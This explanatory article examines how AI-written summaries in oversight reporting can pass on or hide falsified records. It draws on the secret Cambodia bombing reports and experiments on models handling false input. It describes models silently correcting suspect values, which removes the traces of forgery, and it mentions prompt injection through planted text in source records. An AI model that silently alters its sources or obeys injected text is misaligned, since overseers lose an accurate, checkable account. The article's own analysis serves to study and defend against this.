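# Detecting falsified records behind AI-written summaries in oversight reporting

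## How a summary can hide a false record

Regulators, auditors, legislative committees and the safety teams of AI companies seldom see the events they must judge, so they rely on accounts from other people and systems. AI models now write some of the short summaries that reach the person in charge. If one of the underlying records is false, the model may repeat the falsehood, correct it without saying so, or leave out the detail that would have exposed it.

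Public bodies already use AI to review and summarize records. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, questionnaire responses and other data from health facility inspections, according to *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026). Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a model to summarize asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) dates the rollout to April 2026. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the British lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, attaches a model's summary to the referrals its caseworkers read. It does this for about 1,200 cases a month, with no published accuracy figure, according to *An AI Now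 Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026).

An *overseer* is whoever must judge conduct from reports, and a *reporting chain* is the sequence of people and systems that carries an account of an event to the overseer. The *source record* is the first stored account of the event, before anyone summarizes it. The *summarization stage*, here usually an AI model, turns many records into a shorter report. *Laundering* happens when a false record gains credibility along the chain and loses the traces that could expose it. This requires no intent at the summarization stage, because a model can launder a forgery merely by tidying its material.

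### One altered report among two hundred

Suppose a chemical plant must test its pressure relief valves by 30 June. Over the year, inspectors file 200 safety reports on the plant, and an AI model summarizes them in one page for the regulator. One valve was tested late, on Wednesday 8 July, and the inspector entered that date in report 137. Someone at the plant later changed the date to 28 June, a Sunday, when the plant is closed.

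The example is invented, but real agencies can have the same motive. Two employees of the Los Angeles County health department alleged that it had falsified the dates on which it received complaints about nursing homes, according to California Healthline's *L.A. County Health Dept. Allegedly Falsified Nursing Home Records*. State law gave the department 10 days to open an investigation, or 24 hours if a complaint involved a threat of death or serious harm. Recording a later date of receipt would make a late investigation appear to have started on time.

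Report 137 looks normal on its own. The clue appears when you compare its date with the calendar and the other reports. It is the only report dated on a Sunday, and reports 136 and 138, by the same inspector, are both dated 8 July. A capable model can notice all of this, but a 500-word page leaves it an average of only two and a half words per report.

The model can do four things with the false date.

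| Result | A line the summary might contain | What reaches the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| *Pass-through*: the model repeats the false record as fact | "The plant tested every relief valve by the deadline, the last on 28 June." | A falsehood, with the impossible date still in view |
| *Silent correction*: the model changes the suspect value without notice | "One valve test took place on 8 July, eight days late." | The true date, and no sign of the forgery |
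| *Omission*: the model leaves out the suspect record or the detail that makes it suspect | "Inspectors found the relief valves in working order." | Neither the date nor the forgery |
| *Flag*: the model gives explicit notice that the record looks wrong and keeps the original value | "Report 137 puts a valve test on 28 June, a Sunday. Neighboring reports suggest 8 July." | The suspect value, the reason for suspicion and the place to look |

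Silent correction gives the regulator an accurate date but hides the fact that someone falsified a report. A test eight days late is a small breach, but a forged date puts all the plant's records in doubt, because a person willing to move one date across a deadline may have moved others. A regulator who knew about the forgery would pull every report dated shortly before a deadline and ask who had access to the files. The accurate summary gives the regulator no reason to do either.

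Silently correcting an error in a forged record can be worse than copying it into the summary. The forger mistakenly chose a date that fell on a Sunday, which a reader could catch by checking a calendar if the model copied it. Correcting the date removes that clue from the only page the regulator reads. The model may also correct it wrongly. If it treats the Sunday as a typing error and writes Monday 29 June, the nearest working day, the date in the summary is still false and still within the deadline, but is now plausible.

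Most impossible dates are typing slips, and readers want clean text, so correcting the dates is the right policy for many purposes. *Digitalizing Uncertain Information* (2025) observes that operational business systems, such as those of SAP and Salesforce, try to deal with uncertainty before information enters them, whereas intelligence systems have to store and manage it because uncertainty is part of their subject. Oversight systems also need to keep the uncertainty. A model usually cannot tell from the record alone whether a date is a slip or a forgery, and the person who can find out by telephoning the plant needs to know that the date was impossible.

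If a summary flags every minor error, the flag that matters will be hard to spot, and even that flag achieves nothing until someone acts on it. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of research on systems built from language models, found clearer evidence on how individual users respond to stated uncertainty than on how institutions use it in approvals and accountability records. A flag gives the regulator a chance to catch the false record, which the other three results do not, but little is known about how often institutions act on such flags.

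### Unaltered, genuine and true

If the regulator does open report 137, it has to ask whether anyone has altered the record since its author filed it, who wrote it, and whether it is true. People often take a good answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three. This is a serious mistake, because the technical tools that establish whether a record was altered and who wrote it don't show whether it is true.

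A case from Chicago shows that a record can be authentic and still false. The city employed an investigator to visit nursing homes and rehabilitation facilities on behalf of elderly residents. For more than a year, the investigator visited none of the assigned facilities but reported dozens of in-person visits, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Releases Fourth Quarter 2020 Report*. The investigator did write the reports, and the inspector general described no later tampering, so they would have passed any test of authorship or alteration. The evidence against them came from outside the files. Staff at several facilities could not recall meeting the investigator, and one report described a meeting with an employee who no longer worked there, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Chicago nursing home inspector falsified reports for a year, inspector general finds*.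 Like the Sunday date, that impossible meeting is a clue to falsification, and a summary with the line "the investigator met staff at every assigned facility" would have omitted it.

Formal certification establishes who vouches for a record, but it does not ensure that the record is accurate either. The same release from the Chicago Office of Inspector General describes a contractor that submitted certified payrolls every week from 2013 through 2018, with employees' names and home addresses, to show that it was meeting the city's residency rule. The payrolls misrepresented more than 70,000 hours of labor on contracts worth over $162 million.

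### Where the falsehood enters

The Chicago visit reports were *false at entry*, meaning already untrue when their author first recorded them. So were the strike reports that hid the American bombing of Cambodia in 1969–70. Report 137 began as a true record and became false when someone altered it. A falsehood can also originate at the summarization stage, when a model misreads or invents something even though all the underlying records are sound.

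Which check can work depends on whether a record was altered later or was false when first entered. An overseer can detect an alteration by finding an earlier copy, such as the copy of report 137 that the inspector filed on 8 July. If the record was false from the start, the earliest copy will contain the same falsehood, and comparing it with the latest will only give false reassurance. The Los Angeles allegation could involve either kind. If staff logged the right date for a complaint and changed it later, a history of the file would show the change, but if they entered a false date at the start, there was never a true entry to recover.

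Finding errors that the model itself creates requires comparing the summary with its sources. Illingworth reports that the Home Office did this for its asylum tool, and 45 of the 203 summaries it checked (22 percent) failed. A summary can fail without containing an outright falsehood, so this figure does not measure how often the model invents things. Asylum applicants are the people best able to spot the model's errors. They may correct their interview transcript, which is the source record, but they never see the summary that the decision maker reads.

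### Uncertainty absorption and the cost of distance

Organization theorists described much of this long before language models existed. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term *uncertainty absorption* for what happens when people draw inferences from a body of evidence and then pass on the inferences instead of the evidence. Their example, as Hansen and Borch (2021) recount it in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, was a mass of questionnaires that reaches its readers as statistical tables. Large organizations cannot do without this practice. *Artificial Organisations* (2026), which applies March and Simon's work to the design of AI systems, traces it to limited attention and memory: organizations split up problems and information because no individual could process all of it. A regulator could not keep reading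 all 200 reports and every other plant's as well, so it would still need summaries.

March and Simon thought that a reader of such a message could check whether it was consistent with itself and with other messages, but beyond that had to trust the source and the editing. Silent correction harms the reader by defeating those checks. The Sunday date was an inconsistency, and once the model has removed it, the summary is consistent with itself and with the calendar.

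Hansen and Borch drew on 182 interviews in the finance industry, 45 of them with people who applied machine learning to trading, investment or risk. They argue that the models reduced uncertainty about markets but introduced uncertainty about the models themselves, since even experts could not fully explain how some of them reached their outputs. Those models were mostly predictive, and a summary is easier to check than a forecast because it can be compared with its sources. Still, a regulator can question a clerk about a changed date and hold the clerk to the answer, but cannot hold a model to its explanation of its own edit.

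How much uncertainty a system absorbs depends partly on its design. According to *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026), earlier software for turning social media posts into crisis reports typically treated all posts as equally plausible once they were categorized. The system in that paper scores each post separately for plausibility and confidence, and passes both scores to the step that writes the report.

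Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs were concerned with the number of people between an event and the person at the top. Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, wrote in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) of "whispering down the lane," in which error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain (quoted in Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson's Econlib essay on Tullock). Downs argued that the errors might accumulate instead of canceling out because officials want promotion and security, and they shade what they relay upwards. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), a short outline of the theory he later developed in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), he predicted that the top of a tall hierarchy may receive a picture that is too optimistic and too close to its own preconceptions.

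The loss does not depend on self-interest, as a line of arithmetic shows. Suppose that each layer preserves a given telling detail four times in five, independently of the others. The chance that the detail survives four layers is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

The overseer would miss the Sunday date more often than not, even though every layer worked fairly well. A lost detail also stays lost unless someone goes back to the source record, whereas a later error may offset a random error in a number.

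An AI model may replace all four layers with one, but this is an improvement only if the single stage keeps the detail more than 41 percent of the time. With two and a half words per report, it may well not. AI systems can also have several stages, with one model summarizing each batch of reports and another summarizing the summaries. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* covers early work suggesting that such models can amplify, weaken or distort a signal of doubt as they pass it on and weigh it.

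Both men proposed remedies. Downs thought that top officials needed redundant channels and ways around the intermediate levels, even though these look wasteful, to measure the distortion in the official channel. Haeffele and Hobson note that Tullock favored reviewing subordinates' work at random and without warning.

### The order of work

Applying those remedies to AI summaries starts with securing the records, because a link from a summary to a record proves little if anyone could have rewritten the record in the meantime. A *tamper-evident log*, in which altering or deleting an entry leaves detectable signs, would show that report 137 changed after the inspector filed it. An *audit trail*, a dated record of who created or changed what, and why, would help show whose account made the change.

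The overseer then needs *provenance*, the documented origin of a statement and the steps that produced it, to trace the statements in the summary to the records behind them. With provenance, a regulator who reads "8 July" in the summary can open report 137 and find 28 June. Few regulators will open every record, so the summarization stage also has to show its corrections, with the old value beside the new one.

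The overseer can test whether it does so reliably by inserting *planted records*, which are known to be false, and counting how many are flagged. All of this can still miss a record that was false when entered, is consistent with the records around it and has not been changed since. Catching such a record takes *independent evidence*, meaning evidence of the same event that the record's author could not write or alter, such as the plant's gate log for 28 June or testimony from a nurse who never met the inspector.

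## The secret bombing of Cambodia and its two sets of reports

From March 1969 to May 1970, the US Air Force filed strike reports that were false when first entered. They covered Operation Menu, a series of B-52 bomber raids on North Vietnamese and Viet Cong bases in Cambodia, which was officially neutral. The ordinary reports placed these raids in South Vietnam. A second, secret set gave the real targets, so comparing the two can show where the false account began and how far it spread.

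The bases supplied the communist forces fighting across the border, and General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, wanted to bomb them. President Richard Nixon approved the raids in mid-March 1969, after rockets hit Saigon, and insisted on secrecy. Nalty (2000), in *Air War over South Vietnam 1968–1975*, an official Air Force history, writes that Nixon was worried about opposition at home and about Cambodia's ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, who had seemed to hint that he would tolerate raids on the bases if they were secret and endangered no Cambodians. Open bombing would have forced Sihanouk either to endorse it, which might have provoked North Vietnam to extend its control deeper into Cambodia, or to demand that it end, which would have undone Cambodia's improving relations with the United States.

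The people being bombed knew about the bombing. *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2017) quotes General Bruce Palmer, who had held a senior command in Vietnam and later wrote that the reporting system had "nothing to do with keeping the operations secret from the enemy." It also reports that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird favored the bombing but wanted it public. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said the administration had meant to acknowledge the first raid once Cambodia or North Vietnam reacted, but that Hanoi did not protest and Sihanouk did not object. But Cambodia complained to the United Nations more than 100 times during the campaign about American violations of its territory and airspace, though only one complaint specifically concerned B-52s.

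### One mission, two channels

In Nalty's account, each mission began with two requests from Abrams. One went through normal channels and proposed a raid on a target in South Vietnam, close to the Cambodian border. After the usual review, it received approval, a title and a time over the target. The other request went over a special communications link and named the real target in Cambodia. It went to Admiral John McCain, the American commander in the Pacific, and then to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, who approved it only after reviewing evidence that no Cambodian civilians lived nearby. Laird then had to approve it, and might consult Nixon if the place or timing was especially sensitive.

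Both requests went to Guam, where Lieutenant General Alvan Gillem commanded the air division that flew the missions. His planners gave the Cambodian raid the title and time already assigned to the South Vietnamese one. They plotted a course that passed near the South Vietnamese target, which served as the cover and as the alternate the bombers could attack if bad weather or a fault kept them from the Cambodian target.

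Officers briefed the crews as though the attack would be in South Vietnam. Only the pilot and navigator of each aircraft knew for certain that they had crossed the border. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kissinger had suggested keeping the destination from the whole crew, but learned that these two would see it on their instruments.

The bombers flew at night, and a ground radar system called Combat Skyspot directed the release of their bombs. An officer from Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bomber force, visited the Skyspot site before each raid to hand over the real target. Another officer went to a separate radar station that tracked flights near the border and told technicians not to give their usual warning to American aircraft about to enter Cambodian airspace.

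Major Hal Knight supervised the Skyspot crews at Bien Hoa air base in 1969. On the afternoon before a raid, a courier brought him the new targets in a plain manila envelope. The crews did the calculations, prepared computer input tapes and sent the coordinates to the bombers that night. Afterwards Knight burned every scrap of paper with the real location on it and telephoned Saigon to report that the ball game was over. The report on the strike gave the coordinates of the cover target. Nalty adds that the controllers replaced their destroyed calculations with a summary of the flight patterns the bombers would have followed to hit the cover target, which gave the false record supporting detail.

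Two reports on the mission then went up the chain of command. A routine message gave the hours flown, the fuel burned and the bombs dropped. A report over secure channels described the actual strike and gave a first estimate of the damage, usually a count of the secondary explosions the crews had seen. Supply and personnel staff needed the figures in the routine message to replace crews and aircraft and to restock fuel and munitions.

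The routine account was hard to fault because so much of it was true. The bombers had flown the reported hours and dropped the reported bombs, so the number of bombs dropped would have matched the number taken from the stores. The cover target was close to the real one, so the fuel and flying time were plausible too. Anyone who traced the report back to its origin would have found a properly approved request with the same title and time. Some of the reports may even have been accurate, since a crew that met bad weather could bomb the cover target instead.

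Secrecy also ruled out one of the usual checks, photographs taken by reconnaissance aircraft after a raid, because too many people handled the film during processing. Most damage estimates came instead from the crews of low-flying observation planes in a special unit under Abrams. These crews also reported within the small group that already knew about the bombing.

### Who had which account

The division between those who knew and those who did not had little to do with rank.

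| People | What they knew or received |
|---|---|
| Nixon, Kissinger, Laird, the Joint Chiefs and a few senior commanders | The real target in Cambodia |
| Gillem, the pilots and navigators, and the Skyspot controllers | The real target and the cover target |
| The other members of the bomber crews | A briefing for a raid on South Vietnam |
| Supply and personnel staff | True figures for hours, fuel and bombs, under a South Vietnamese mission |
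| The Secretary of the Air Force and its Vice Chief of Staff | Nothing about the raids on Cambodia |
| Readers of the Air Force's statistical summaries | Sorties over South Vietnam |
| A few members of Congress | Private word of the raids |

A major at a radar site thus knew more about the raids than the Secretary of the Air Force, who could have read every routine report without learning of them. Downs's remedy of adding channels around the official one would have helped only if one of them had reached someone like Knight. Another office working from the same routine messages would have confirmed the false account.

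### From the radar site to the Senate

Once the strike reports reached the people who compiled statistics, the falsehood became a matter of arithmetic. The Air Force's statistical summaries listed all the Menu raids under South Vietnam. Nalty puts their number at 3,875 sorties, a sortie being one flight by one aircraft, and estimates that roughly one in five of the B-52 sorties listed for South Vietnam in those months had actually hit Cambodia. If so, the summaries listed about

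3,875 × 5 ≈ 19,400

sorties for the South, of which about 15,500 belonged there. They overstated the B-52 effort in South Vietnam by a quarter and left the Menu raids out of Cambodia's figures altogether. The total for the two countries together was still correct, because the false reports moved sorties from one country to the other without adding or removing any.

The summarization stage is a clear case of laundering without intent. At Bien Hoa, the person who wrote the false reports knew they were false, the evidence was burned, and a real set of coordinates contradicted the reports. None of this applies to a table of monthly totals. A clerk who added up the reports correctly would have produced a false table in good faith, and it would have looked more authoritative than any of the reports behind it. The table would also have left out the individual coordinates, the only part of the false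 account that anyone could have checked on the ground.

The size of the campaign is in some doubt. Air & Space Forces Magazine also gives 3,875, but calls them missions. Time magazine gave 3,630 in its coverage of the 1973 hearings, and the caption to a magazine extract from Carolyn Woods Eisenberg's history *Fire and Rain* gives 3,695 attacks. The highest figure is less than 7 percent above the lowest.

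Accounts of the first raid, on 18 March 1969, differ by more. According to Nalty, 59 of the 60 scheduled bombers hit targets near the Fishhook, a piece of Cambodia that juts into South Vietnam. Air & Space Forces Magazine says 48 bombers were diverted there. Both could be right if about a dozen aircraft bombed the South Vietnamese side of the border that night and Nalty counted them as part of the operation. Different choices about which aircraft to count might also explain some of the disagreement about the total.

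The fullest figures came later, in a 599-page volume on the bombing that the House Judiciary Committee published in 1974. Edwin Moise's *Vietnam War Bibliography*, at Clemson University, calls them the most detailed Defense Department statistics on the air war he had seen. An Air Force general, Raymond Furlong, had compiled them by month, type of aircraft and country. The Defense Department could therefore produce a proper breakdown once Congress knew what to ask for. Burning the papers at Bien Hoa had removed the true location from the ordinary files, but it had already been sent elsewhere in the secure reports.

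Before that, the department had given Congress a much less complete account. When the Senate Armed Services Committee asked in March 1973 for records of air operations in Cambodia, the department's report listed no B-52 attacks before May 1970. Around the same time, the committee received detailed monthly figures on American air power in Indochina going back to 1965. According to Clemson University, it was "somewhat annoyed" when it found out soon afterwards how incomplete the figures were.

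The starting date in the March report would not have looked odd. American and South Vietnamese ground troops had entered Cambodia openly on 1 May 1970, and open bombing had followed. Announcing the invasion on television, Nixon said that neither country had moved against the bases in the previous five years. A senator who compared the Pentagon's report with the president's speech would have found that they agreed. Both were wrong for the same reason, so their agreement was not evidence that either was accurate.

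### Weizenbaum and the Pentagon's computers

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the computers a larger part in the deception, claiming in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that Pentagon computers had turned true reports of the raids into false ones. The claim suited the book's main argument, that computers should not perform some tasks even if they can. The magazine *Computers and People* (1976) carried his statement of that argument when it reprinted the book's preface and introduction.

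The official history does not support this version of events. In Nalty's account, the reports were already false when they left the radar sites, because people there had burned the true calculations and written substitutes. A computer given those substitutes would have produced false totals without any special instructions. The account of Bien Hoa mentions a computer only before the raid, when the crews prepared input tapes with the real coordinates.

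Somebody may have altered the data again in Washington, but the outcome can be explained without that. Nalty and Air & Space Forces Magazine leave open whether the people who compiled the March 1973 report used a computerized database, worked from paper, or knew about the raids and left them out.

If Weizenbaum were right, the field reports would have been accurate, and an overseer investigating the false summary could have exposed the deception by comparing them with the computer's output. But the field reports were also false, so they would have matched the output exactly. Inspecting the computer would have shown that it was working as designed, and sealing its logs against later changes would only have preserved the cover coordinates.

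### How the raids came to light

The press had most of the story within two months. A week after the first raid, Jack Walsh of United Press International reported that Abrams was seeking permission to bomb the Cambodian bases. On 9 May 1969, William Beecher wrote in *The New York Times* that B-52s had already done so. Nixon was alarmed, and at Kissinger's request the FBI tapped the telephones of 17 people to find the source, but it did not find one.

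Beecher's article led to little further reporting. Nalty suggests that the lack of reaction from military and civilian leaders may have discouraged other journalists. The Air Force's records made official silence easier to maintain. Anyone who checked the article against the Air Force's statistics would have found no such raids, and would have had to choose between believing an unnamed source and believing an official table.

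Knight had objected to the false reports. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, this led to two poor performance ratings. The Air Force passed him over for promotion, and he resigned. In December 1972 he wrote about the bombing to Senator William Proxmire, a well-known critic of the Pentagon, who forwarded the letter to Senator Harold Hughes, a member of the Armed Services Committee. Hughes did not use it right away. If he already had the letter when the Pentagon's report arrived the following spring, he was the only committee member with an account from someone who had handled both the true coordinates and the false ones.

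General George Brown appeared before the committee on 12 July 1973 as the nominee for Air Force chief of staff. Brown had commanded the Seventh Air Force in Vietnam during the raids. Hughes asked whether there had been air strikes in Cambodia before May 1970. Brown asked the committee to go into closed session and then said yes.

According to a chronology in The VVA Veteran, sources were reporting by 14 July that Knight had told the committee about widespread falsification of records, and Hughes asked for wider hearings the next day. On 16 July the new defense secretary, James Schlesinger, acknowledged the bombing. The hearings ran until 9 August, and Clemson University lists Abrams, Furlong and two chairmen of the Joint Chiefs among the witnesses.

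The reports concealed the raids from most of Congress for more than four years, until Hughes put a specific question to a person who knew the answer. The committee had already asked in general terms for records of air operations in Cambodia, but the records it received did not reveal the raids. Hughes could ask about the period before May 1970 because Knight had written to Congress that there was something to find there. Without that letter, the committee would have needed to test the reports at random. Because one sortie in five was recorded in the wrong country, even a small sample might have exposed the problem, provided that the committee could check it against something other than the Air Force's own routine files.

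In 2000, long after the 1973 disclosures, the government declassified Air Force data that showed another 2,565 sorties over Cambodia between 1965 and 1968, under President Lyndon Johnson. These sorties dropped 214 tons of bombs in all, compared with more than 100,000 tons in the Menu raids.

### The officials' defense

The officials responsible denied falsifying anything. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs during the raids, testified that Nixon had personally demanded the tightest possible security and that the military had worked out the dual reporting to provide it. A charge of falsification under military law requires an "intent to deceive," and Wheeler said there had been none, because the key people in the chain of command knew the truth.

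This is a serious argument because, unlike a commander whose subordinate lies about where the bombs fell, these commanders had designed the false report themselves and were reading an accurate one. The routine report still worked for the supply staff, who needed to know how many bombs to order but not where they had fallen. In August 1973 the Pentagon told Congress that everyone in the reporting chain had received and reported whatever they had a "need to know," and that people outside the secret could not tell a Menu sortie from any other.

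That last point also weakens the defense, because the system could have withheld the location instead of falsifying it. A report marked "target withheld" would have kept the secret from the supply staff while letting any later reader see that something was missing. It would also have invited questions, which is presumably why the planners preferred a false location to a blank. The false reports would mislead anyone outside the secret who later relied on them, and in 1973 that included a Senate committee with a constitutional role in overseeing the war. By then the diplomatic reason for the secrecy had lapsed, since Sihanouk had lost power before the invasion of 1970.

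Laird said he had approved "a separate reporting procedure" but no falsification, and had not known that records were being burned. The Pentagon said that officials at higher levels had authorized the procedures Knight described, including the destruction of documents, but which officials it meant remained in dispute.

A memorandum that the committee released in August 1973 weakened Laird's position. Wheeler had written it on 20 November 1969, and Laird had initialed it. It recommended sending 41 B-52s against targets in Cambodia while other B-52s bombed cover targets in South Vietnam and Laos, which would provide "a credible story for replies to press inquiries." Time concluded that Laird had approved falsified reporting, but the words it quoted show only that he accepted a plan to mislead the press with real bombing. They do not mention the coordinates in strike reports. Since the plan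 included real strikes on the cover targets, someone who visited one in South Vietnam to check a report would have found fresh craters.

Kissinger told *The New York Times* that the White House had neither ordered nor known of any falsification, which he called "deplorable." But in his memoirs he wrote of "the double bookkeeping the Pentagon had devised" and defended it as necessary for keeping track of supplies. He may have meant that the White House asked for secrecy and left the method to others, which would fit Wheeler's testimony. In that case, White House officials could truthfully deny ordering the falsification, even though they had asked for the secrecy.

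The administration could also point out that it had told some members of Congress. Nalty names five who had received information by the summer of 1969. Two, Gerald Ford and Leslie Arends, were leaders of the Republican minority in the House. The other three, Representative Mendel Rivers and Senators Richard Russell and John Stennis, were Democrats on committees that dealt with the armed services or their budgets. Laird told a few other members of these committees.

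Five years later, nobody could establish exactly what they had heard. Rivers had died by then. On 30 July 1974, the House Judiciary Committee debated whether to include the bombing in its articles of impeachment against Nixon. Elizabeth Holtzman said that Arends could not remember being told but might have been, according to a transcript from the WPA Film Library. Caldwell Butler replied that the Defense Department had testified that Arends was informed. In another WPA Film Library transcript of the debate, Don Edwards objected that the members who were told had been "very carefully selected." The committee decided against an article on the falsified records.

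The administration told some members of Congress about the raids in private briefings, which counts in its favor. But the briefings did nothing to inform Congress as an institution. A member who had been briefed could not easily act on the information without breaking a confidence, and could forget it, retire or die. The rest of Congress would look in the files, which held the false account.

### The Lavelle affair

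A second case of alleged false reporting had reached Congress a year earlier. General John Lavelle commanded the Seventh Air Force in 1971–72, when the rules of engagement restricted attacks on North Vietnam largely to "protective reaction," meaning a response to enemy fire or an immediate threat. A sergeant's letter set off an inquiry into whether crews were falsely reporting enemy action to justify raids their commanders had already planned. The Air Force dismissed Lavelle in 1972 and forced him to retire with two stars instead of four.

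Like Menu, the Lavelle affair came to light because someone who worked with the reports wrote to an outsider. But the Menu reports followed a procedure that senior officials had set up, whereas Lavelle, a field commander, was accused of misleading senior officials.

That charge has weakened over time. A House subcommittee report of December 1972 was already quite favorable to Lavelle, and in 2009 the Air Force decided he had suffered an injustice, according to Clemson University. White House tapes released in 2002 and 2003 showed that Nixon had authorized many of the strikes. Lavelle's defenders now argue that he neither broke the rules nor falsified any reports.

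The first disputed raids show why the question is difficult. On 7 and 8 November 1971, Lavelle's crews bombed two North Vietnamese airfields, at Dong Hoi and Quang Lang. *Examining the Lavelle Affair* (2026) reports that they met ground fire both times. Admiral Thomas Moorer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had expected such fire at Quang Lang and believed the rules would therefore allow the raid. General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, told the Senate ten months later that the raids had broken the rules because they were planned beforehand. At the time of the raids, he had complained to Lavelle only about poor bombing.

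A report that the crews came under fire on those two days would have been true, but it could still have left out the fact Ryan later treated as decisive, that the raids were planned in advance. The tapes help settle whether Lavelle had permission, but not whether the reports were accurate. Nixon had also authorized the Menu raids, and the reports on those were falsified.

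## What language models do with false source material

The clerks who added up the Air Force's bombing reports could not tell that the coordinates were false. A language model has a better chance of detecting many kinds of false record, because it can compare hundreds of documents at once and has learned a lot about the world in training. In experiments, though, models usually repeat false material unless somebody asks them to look for errors. Most of these experiments use encyclopedia facts, medical notes or research papers, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would go wrong with inspection reports.

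### False data, faithfully repeated

The closest thing to a direct test of whether models pass false source material into their output is *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), from Charles University in Prague. The team collected facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, then made false versions by swapping in other names, places and dates, and fictional versions with invented names, for a total of 2,847 inputs. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had to express each input in a sentence or two. Another model, Kimi K3, scored every result from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the input. The average was 4.49 for true inputs and 4.44 for false ones.

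The models often failed to notice the false inputs. When the researchers asked the same models to label each input as factual, counterfactual or fictional, the best was right 54 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. But noticing made almost no difference to what the models wrote, and a model could label a statement false in this test and still present it as fact in the writing test. The two largest models averaged 4.94 on inputs they had labeled factual and 4.92 on inputs they had labeled counterfactual.

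The instructions partly explain this. They required the models to use only the facts supplied, keep every number and date exactly as given, and output only the sentence, so a model that obeyed could not add a warning. An agency that wants to stop its summarizer from inventing facts might well write similar instructions, and would then get the same behavior. The models also did little or no reasoning before answering, which may have affected the results.

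The style of a false record can also make a model more likely to accept it. *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, an article about AI in hospital records, describes tests in which leading models accepted false medical claims and elaborated on them when the claims were written in confident clinical language. Forged official records usually have this advantage because forgers copy the format of genuine ones.

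### Memory against the page

A language model writes piece by piece, and each piece depends on both the text in front of the model, called its context, and what training has left in its parameters, which researchers call its memory. When the two conflict, the output can follow the context, which is called pass-through, or follow memory without mentioning the conflict, which is called silent correction.

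Early experiments differed widely in how often models followed the supplied text rather than their memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of them. In a 2021 study, models answered from memory 47 percent of the time after researchers replaced a name in a passage. In a later study, models followed the context 96 percent of the time when the false passage was fluent and coherent. In a third, which supplied 50 to 100 passages at once, models answered from memory less than 3.6 percent of the time.

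These models are old, so the exact rates matter less now than the pattern. Changing one date in one report is similar to replacing a name in a passage, and the model may well override the change. The Menu reports were more like the coherent passages, and there were thousands of them, so a model would probably have repeated their contents.

The task also affects what models do with false source material. Sun, Bai and Dredze (*Task Matters*, 2025) first identified the questions that each of six models answered consistently. They then gave the models passages that agreed with those answers, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them absurdly, and varied the instructions.

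When a model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted the model's memory. When the models had to answer from the passage alone, all six were less accurate if it contradicted their memory. GPT-5.2, the most advanced of the six, was about 31 percentage points less accurate with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with its memory. When the task was to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 was 89.2 percent accurate with an agreeing passage, 71.8 percent with an absurd one, and 33.7 percent with a plausible false one.

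Instructions therefore influence whether a model relies on its context or its memory, but don't fully determine it. "Stick to the records" makes a summarizer more likely to repeat false claims from the records, while "make sure the summary is accurate" makes it more likely to correct them without saying so. An overseer needs the model to report when the record conflicts with its own knowledge, which neither instruction requires.

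Sun and colleagues did include a task closer to flagging. The model received two contradictory passages and, to score well, had to recognize that both answers were possible and explain the conflict. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 out of 100 when the false passage was absurd and 59.7 when it was plausible. All six models did worse with plausible falsehoods, the kind a competent forger would write. The researchers also found that repeating a passage could increase a model's reliance on it as much as adding an explanation did. A false statement copied into thirty reports may therefore gain weight through repetition alone.

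Engineers cannot easily adjust this balance inside the model. Some researchers identified attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, that favor either context or memory. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later work found that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly, so altering a single head may not reliably steer the model toward context or memory.

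These experiments mostly use public facts, which a model may have learned in training. Oversight work involves private details that no model has learned, such as when an inspector tested a particular valve. A model can check those details only against the other records and general knowledge like the calendar, so pass-through is probably more common in oversight than in tests that use public facts.

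Making a model follow its sources more closely also carries a security risk. Sun and colleagues warn that a model that follows its context blindly may be more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in a source document to steer the summarizer. A person who can write to one record might then influence how the summary treats the others.

### Corrections without notice

No experiment seems to have measured how often models silently correct a suspect value in a summary. Studies of conflicts between context and memory record which answer a model gives, but usually not whether the output mentions the conflict, so they count a silent correction like any other wrong answer.

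In one clear example from Kochelka and colleagues, the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 instead of 1620. Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, even though its instructions were to preserve every date. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born. The researchers counted both responses as errors, although only the second indicated that something was wrong with the data.

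Such corrections were probably rare in their experiment. The error category most likely to include them, wrong or added names and values, appeared in 0.7 percent of the large models' outputs on inputs labeled counterfactual and 0.6 percent on inputs labeled factual. The researchers caution that these error labels are less reliable than the overall scores. The task also forbade changes, so a request for a clear and accurate summary might produce many more corrections.

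Models make unannounced changes when they transcribe documents. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) examined models that turn images of historical Uruguayan documents into text. Some fixed certain mistakes in spelling, punctuation or capitalization but left others. A reader who sees the remaining mistakes might reasonably take the transcript for an exact copy. If an agency uses a model to transcribe scanned paper records before summarizing them, an error that could help reveal a falsified record might be corrected before the summarizer receives the text.

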